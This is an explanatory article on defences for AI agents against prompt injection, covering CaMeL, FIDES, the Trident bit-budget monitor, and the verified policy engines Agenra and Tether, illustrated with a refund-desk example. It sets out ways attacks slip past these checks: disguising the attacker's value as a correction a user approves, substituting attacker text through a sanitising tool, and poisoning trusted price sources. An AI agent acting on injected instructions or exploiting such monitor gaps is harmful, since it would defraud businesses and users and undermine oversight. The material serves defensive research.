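CaMeL and FIDES, two defences for AI agents from 2025, also label data. In CaMeL, one model turns the user's request into a program before reading any outside data. A second model extracts values from untrusted text, and an interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A policy checks these records before each tool call. FIDES separately labels data for trustworthiness and confidentiality. It hides untrusted values from the model that plans the agent's actions, but a separate model can answer restricted questions about them.

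Untrusted labels tend to spread, because anything computed from an untrusted value becomes untrusted too. If an email helped to approve last month's refund for a mug, the customer's refund total for the year depends on untrusted text. With strict labelling, every later decision that uses the total would be untrusted, even after a clerk had confirmed the damage. The shop can safely relabel this total as trusted because a false claim can only raise it, and a higher total only blocks automatic payments.

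Agents have a harder version of this problem, which researchers call label creep. In an ordinary program, an untrusted value may decide which branch runs, but its influence on control flow can end when the branches rejoin. An agent chooses each step based on everything it has read so far, so an untrusted value can influence every later decision. If every later action inherits the labels on what the agent has read, the agent soon can't do anything that requires trusted data.

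Palumbo and colleagues ran two policies in FORGE on AgentDojo to measure how such limits affect task completion. The first, taken from FIDES, blocked consequential actions whenever the agent had read untrusted text. The agent completed 33.2% of tasks under this policy when there was no attack. The second policy, which produced the 62.5% in the table, checked individual arguments. If a user asks the agent to email a document summary to a named colleague, the address comes from the user, so the agent may send the email after reading the document. Attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time under both policies. The comparison didn't include FIDES's hiding of values, which might have let its policy permit more actions.

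Checking where an argument came from isn't always enough. If a user asks an agent to delete the largest file, the right name and a wrong one come from the same file listing. FORGE therefore works out which file is the largest and compares it with the agent's choice. But after the agent deletes that file, the next-largest file tops a new listing, and the agent could delete that one too. A further rule blocks a deletion if a different file was the largest in any listing the agent has read.

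### Counting the bits that reach a decision

*Trident*, posted in November 2026, describes a way to let an agent act on untrusted text without labelling all its later decisions. It limits how much information, measured in bits, the agent can get from the text. As in the agents that Jacob and colleagues tested, the planner chooses actions without reading untrusted text, and a separate model reads the text and answers the planner's questions. Trident adds a policy model, which writes the rules for a task from the user's request and the administrator's standing policy before any model reads untrusted data. A monitor made of ordinary code checks every answer and action.

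An answer with a fixed, finite set of possible values can go to the planner, and the monitor counts its capacity against a budget. Capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible values. Other values, such as free text, remain sealed, so the planner can't read them but can pass them to a tool if the policy allows it.

| Question | Charge in bits |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 |
| Which of k categories? | log₂ k |
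| Which of n candidates, or none? | log₂(n + 1) |
| How many, up to N? | log₂(N + 1) |
| Free text, returned sealed | 0 |

The planner checks whether the caterer's email contains an invoice, which counts as 1 bit, and which of three vendors sent it, which counts as log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The 2 × 3 = 6 possible pairs of answers give a total of about 2.58 bits, whichever pair comes back. The amount and a draft reply stay sealed.

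The administrator sets an influence budget, β, for these answers. A second budget, σ, covers feedback, such as whether a tool call succeeded, that could reveal something about hidden data. The planner's behaviour can depend on untrusted text only through the answers and feedback counted against these budgets. An attacker can therefore produce at most 2^(β+σ) different observable traces, where a trace records the planner's proposals, the monitor's replies and the calls that ran. If both budgets are zero, the untrusted text cannot change the trace.

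The researchers proved this bound and checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. The bound applies to comparisons between runs with the same trusted inputs, random choices and user approvals. It assumes that every action passes through the monitor, tool descriptions list everything a tool reads or changes, calls run one at a time, and the planner can't learn anything from timing. It doesn't require any model to behave well.

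A trace leaves out the contents of sealed values. If the amount is sealed, a payment of 40 and a payment of 4,900 produce the same trace, so the shop still needs a cap on the amount.

### Trident's results and the human reviewer

The researchers tested Trident on ReplanInject, a new benchmark of 45 tasks. Most of them require the agent to read untrusted text and let it determine part of the plan. If the policy doesn't cover an action but the administrator's standing policy permits it, the monitor asks the user for approval. The table shows results under attack when the user approves every request:

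| Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, Trident | Attacks succeeding, undefended | Attacks succeeding, Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 54.2% | 68.1% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.9% | 64.4% | 12.9% | 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23.3% | 55.2% | 62.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.1% | 74.2% | 26.0% | 3.9% |

In the best case, where the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, no attack succeeded. The strongest attack designed against Trident presented the attacker's value as a correction to something the user had asked for. It succeeded 10.0% of the time when the user approved everything, and a real user might well approve such a request because the action looks like the expected one. Trident issued about one approval request per attacked run, and fewer than 9% of these requests showed the attacker's action.

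CaMeL let no attacks through, but with GPT-4.1 it completed only 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, its policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. The benchmark was designed around tasks that CaMeL's fixed plans handle badly. FIDES did better than Trident in one comparison, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and user approvals, where it completed 75.2% of attacked runs but asked for approval more often.

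Sealed values, the policy and the user's review provided the protection in these results, because the researchers set the bit budgets too high to stop anything. The median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Even 24 bits allow 16.8 million traces. The researchers estimated that capping each budget at 32 bits would have reduced attacks on GPT-4.1 from 4.1% to 3.1% and completed tasks from 54.2% to 49.0%. Together, two 32-bit budgets still allow 2⁶⁴ traces, or about 18 quintillion.

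### Measuring the refund form

The original refund form allows 8,008 combinations, or about 13 bits: 2 for the reason, 1 for suspicion and almost 10 for the amount. The original rule approves the 201 combinations with `damaged`, `false` and an amount from 0 to 200.

Taking the price from the order database removes the amount from the form and leaves 8 combinations, or 3 bits. That is a large reduction, but an attacker needs only one bit to change a refusal into an approval. If the rule had no lower cap, changing the reason from `other` to `damaged` on an order that cost 150 would still release the full price.

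A limit on a form's capacity in bits restricts how many outcomes an attacker can choose among, but not how much harm each one can do. Suppose one form contains a single yes-or-no field that releases a refund of 5,000, and another contains an amount from 0 to 1,000, for which the shop never pays more than 50. The first form has a capacity of 1 bit and the second almost 10, yet the first can lose a hundred times as much money.

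Capacity is still useful for finding fields that let an attacker do more than the developer expected, such as a free-text explanation that another model will read. Trident's budgets apply to one task, so a customer who sends a thousand emails gets a thousand new budgets. The shop therefore has to use its own records to limit repeated claims.

### What verified policy engines prove

A bug in the code that enforces a cap could make the cap useless. Some recent policy engines use Lean to prove that their central functions follow their specifications.

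*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an engine that tracks permissions an agent can use up. In its example, an agent must remove the private fields from a report, look up Alice's address and email her the result once. The application names the tool that may supply the address and the tool that must produce the email's text. The user's permissions and the application's limits must both allow each call.

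Agenra's proofs establish that no call exceeds either set of limits, that an address the agent discovers comes from the designated lookup, and that a restricted argument comes from the declared tool. The engine uses up a permission before the call runs and doesn't restore it if the call fails. This is sensible for refunds, since a payment service that times out may already have sent the money. But a customer whose payment really failed would lose part of the yearly allowance until a clerk corrected it.

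Loosening such a limit can block calls that used to work. Suppose an agent has a single-use permission to delete file B, followed by one to delete file A, and the engine uses the first permission that fits. If the developer extends the first permission to cover both files, deleting A uses it up, and the agent can no longer delete B. The agent can also delete A twice if someone recreates it. Agenra checks whether a revision preserves every sequence of calls that used to work. In a test of 51 revisions, it approved all 21 that preserved these sequences and none of the other 30.

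A revision can preserve all the old behaviour and still be unsafe. Raising the limit on emails to Alice from one to two still permits every old sequence, but it also allows a second email. If the refund shop raised its yearly limit from 100 to 200, every claim it used to approve would still pass, but a dishonest customer could take twice as much.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine for agents that run commands on a computer. Tether runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and holds back the command's network requests. It records the command's requests to the operating system and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy permits the actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

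Tether's labels let it allow a command once and block the same command later. An agent may upload a harmless report, but if it then copies a confidential file over the report, Tether blocks a second upload. The label follows the data even if the agent first copies it through several temporary files. If a script reads one file and writes another, Tether cautiously assumes that data passed between them, which can block a harmless command.

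Sistla and colleagues proved four properties of the policy engine:

- Adding a rule that permits an action can't override an existing denial.
- No rule can bypass a policy that the developer has marked as required.
- The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision.
- A denied action doesn't change the engine's record of labels and privileges.

They tested, but didn't prove, that Tether translates the recorded system activity correctly. The tests generated many ways to move data between files and compared Tether's decisions with the expected ones. On two coding benchmarks, Tether stopped every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. Attacks outside that scope included some that worked through databases or background programs, whose activity Tether can't follow in detail, and others that had harmful purposes but broke no rule about the movement of data.

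### What the application must get right

The proofs apply to the policy and tool descriptions that the application supplies. If a tool deletes two files but its description lists only one, Agenra can approve a deletion that nobody authorised. At the refund desk, a payment tool might add shipping costs to the price. If its description omits this, the engine could enforce a cap of 50 while the shop pays 58.

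Source labels can be wrong too. If the `price_paid` fact comes from a product's current listing instead of the receipt, an outside seller could raise the listed price after a sale, and an accomplice who bought the product could claim a refund larger than the amount paid. The engine would label the attacker's number `trusted`, as configured. A trusted source must contain the value the rule needs, and the relevant attackers must not be able to change it.

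A policy can also omit a condition. Agenra's report policy required the email's text to come from the tool that removes private fields, but it didn't restrict the tool's input. An agent could therefore run an attacker's text through the tool and send the result to Alice instead of the report, and every proof would still hold. Shivakumar and colleagues showed that also requiring the tool's input to be the original report blocked this substitution.

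Tests can find such omissions only if they include the right cases. Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate an airline's written policy into Datalog five times. Each translation agreed with a model judge on every decision recorded during its construction. Two translations succeeded in all 15 new conversations, but one succeeded in only 10 because it had treated a condition for insurance claims as a requirement for every cancellation. The recorded conversations contained three cancellations, all of which broke the policy, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have passed. A refund desk should therefore test its rules on valid claims as well as fraudulent ones, including claims just above and below each cap.
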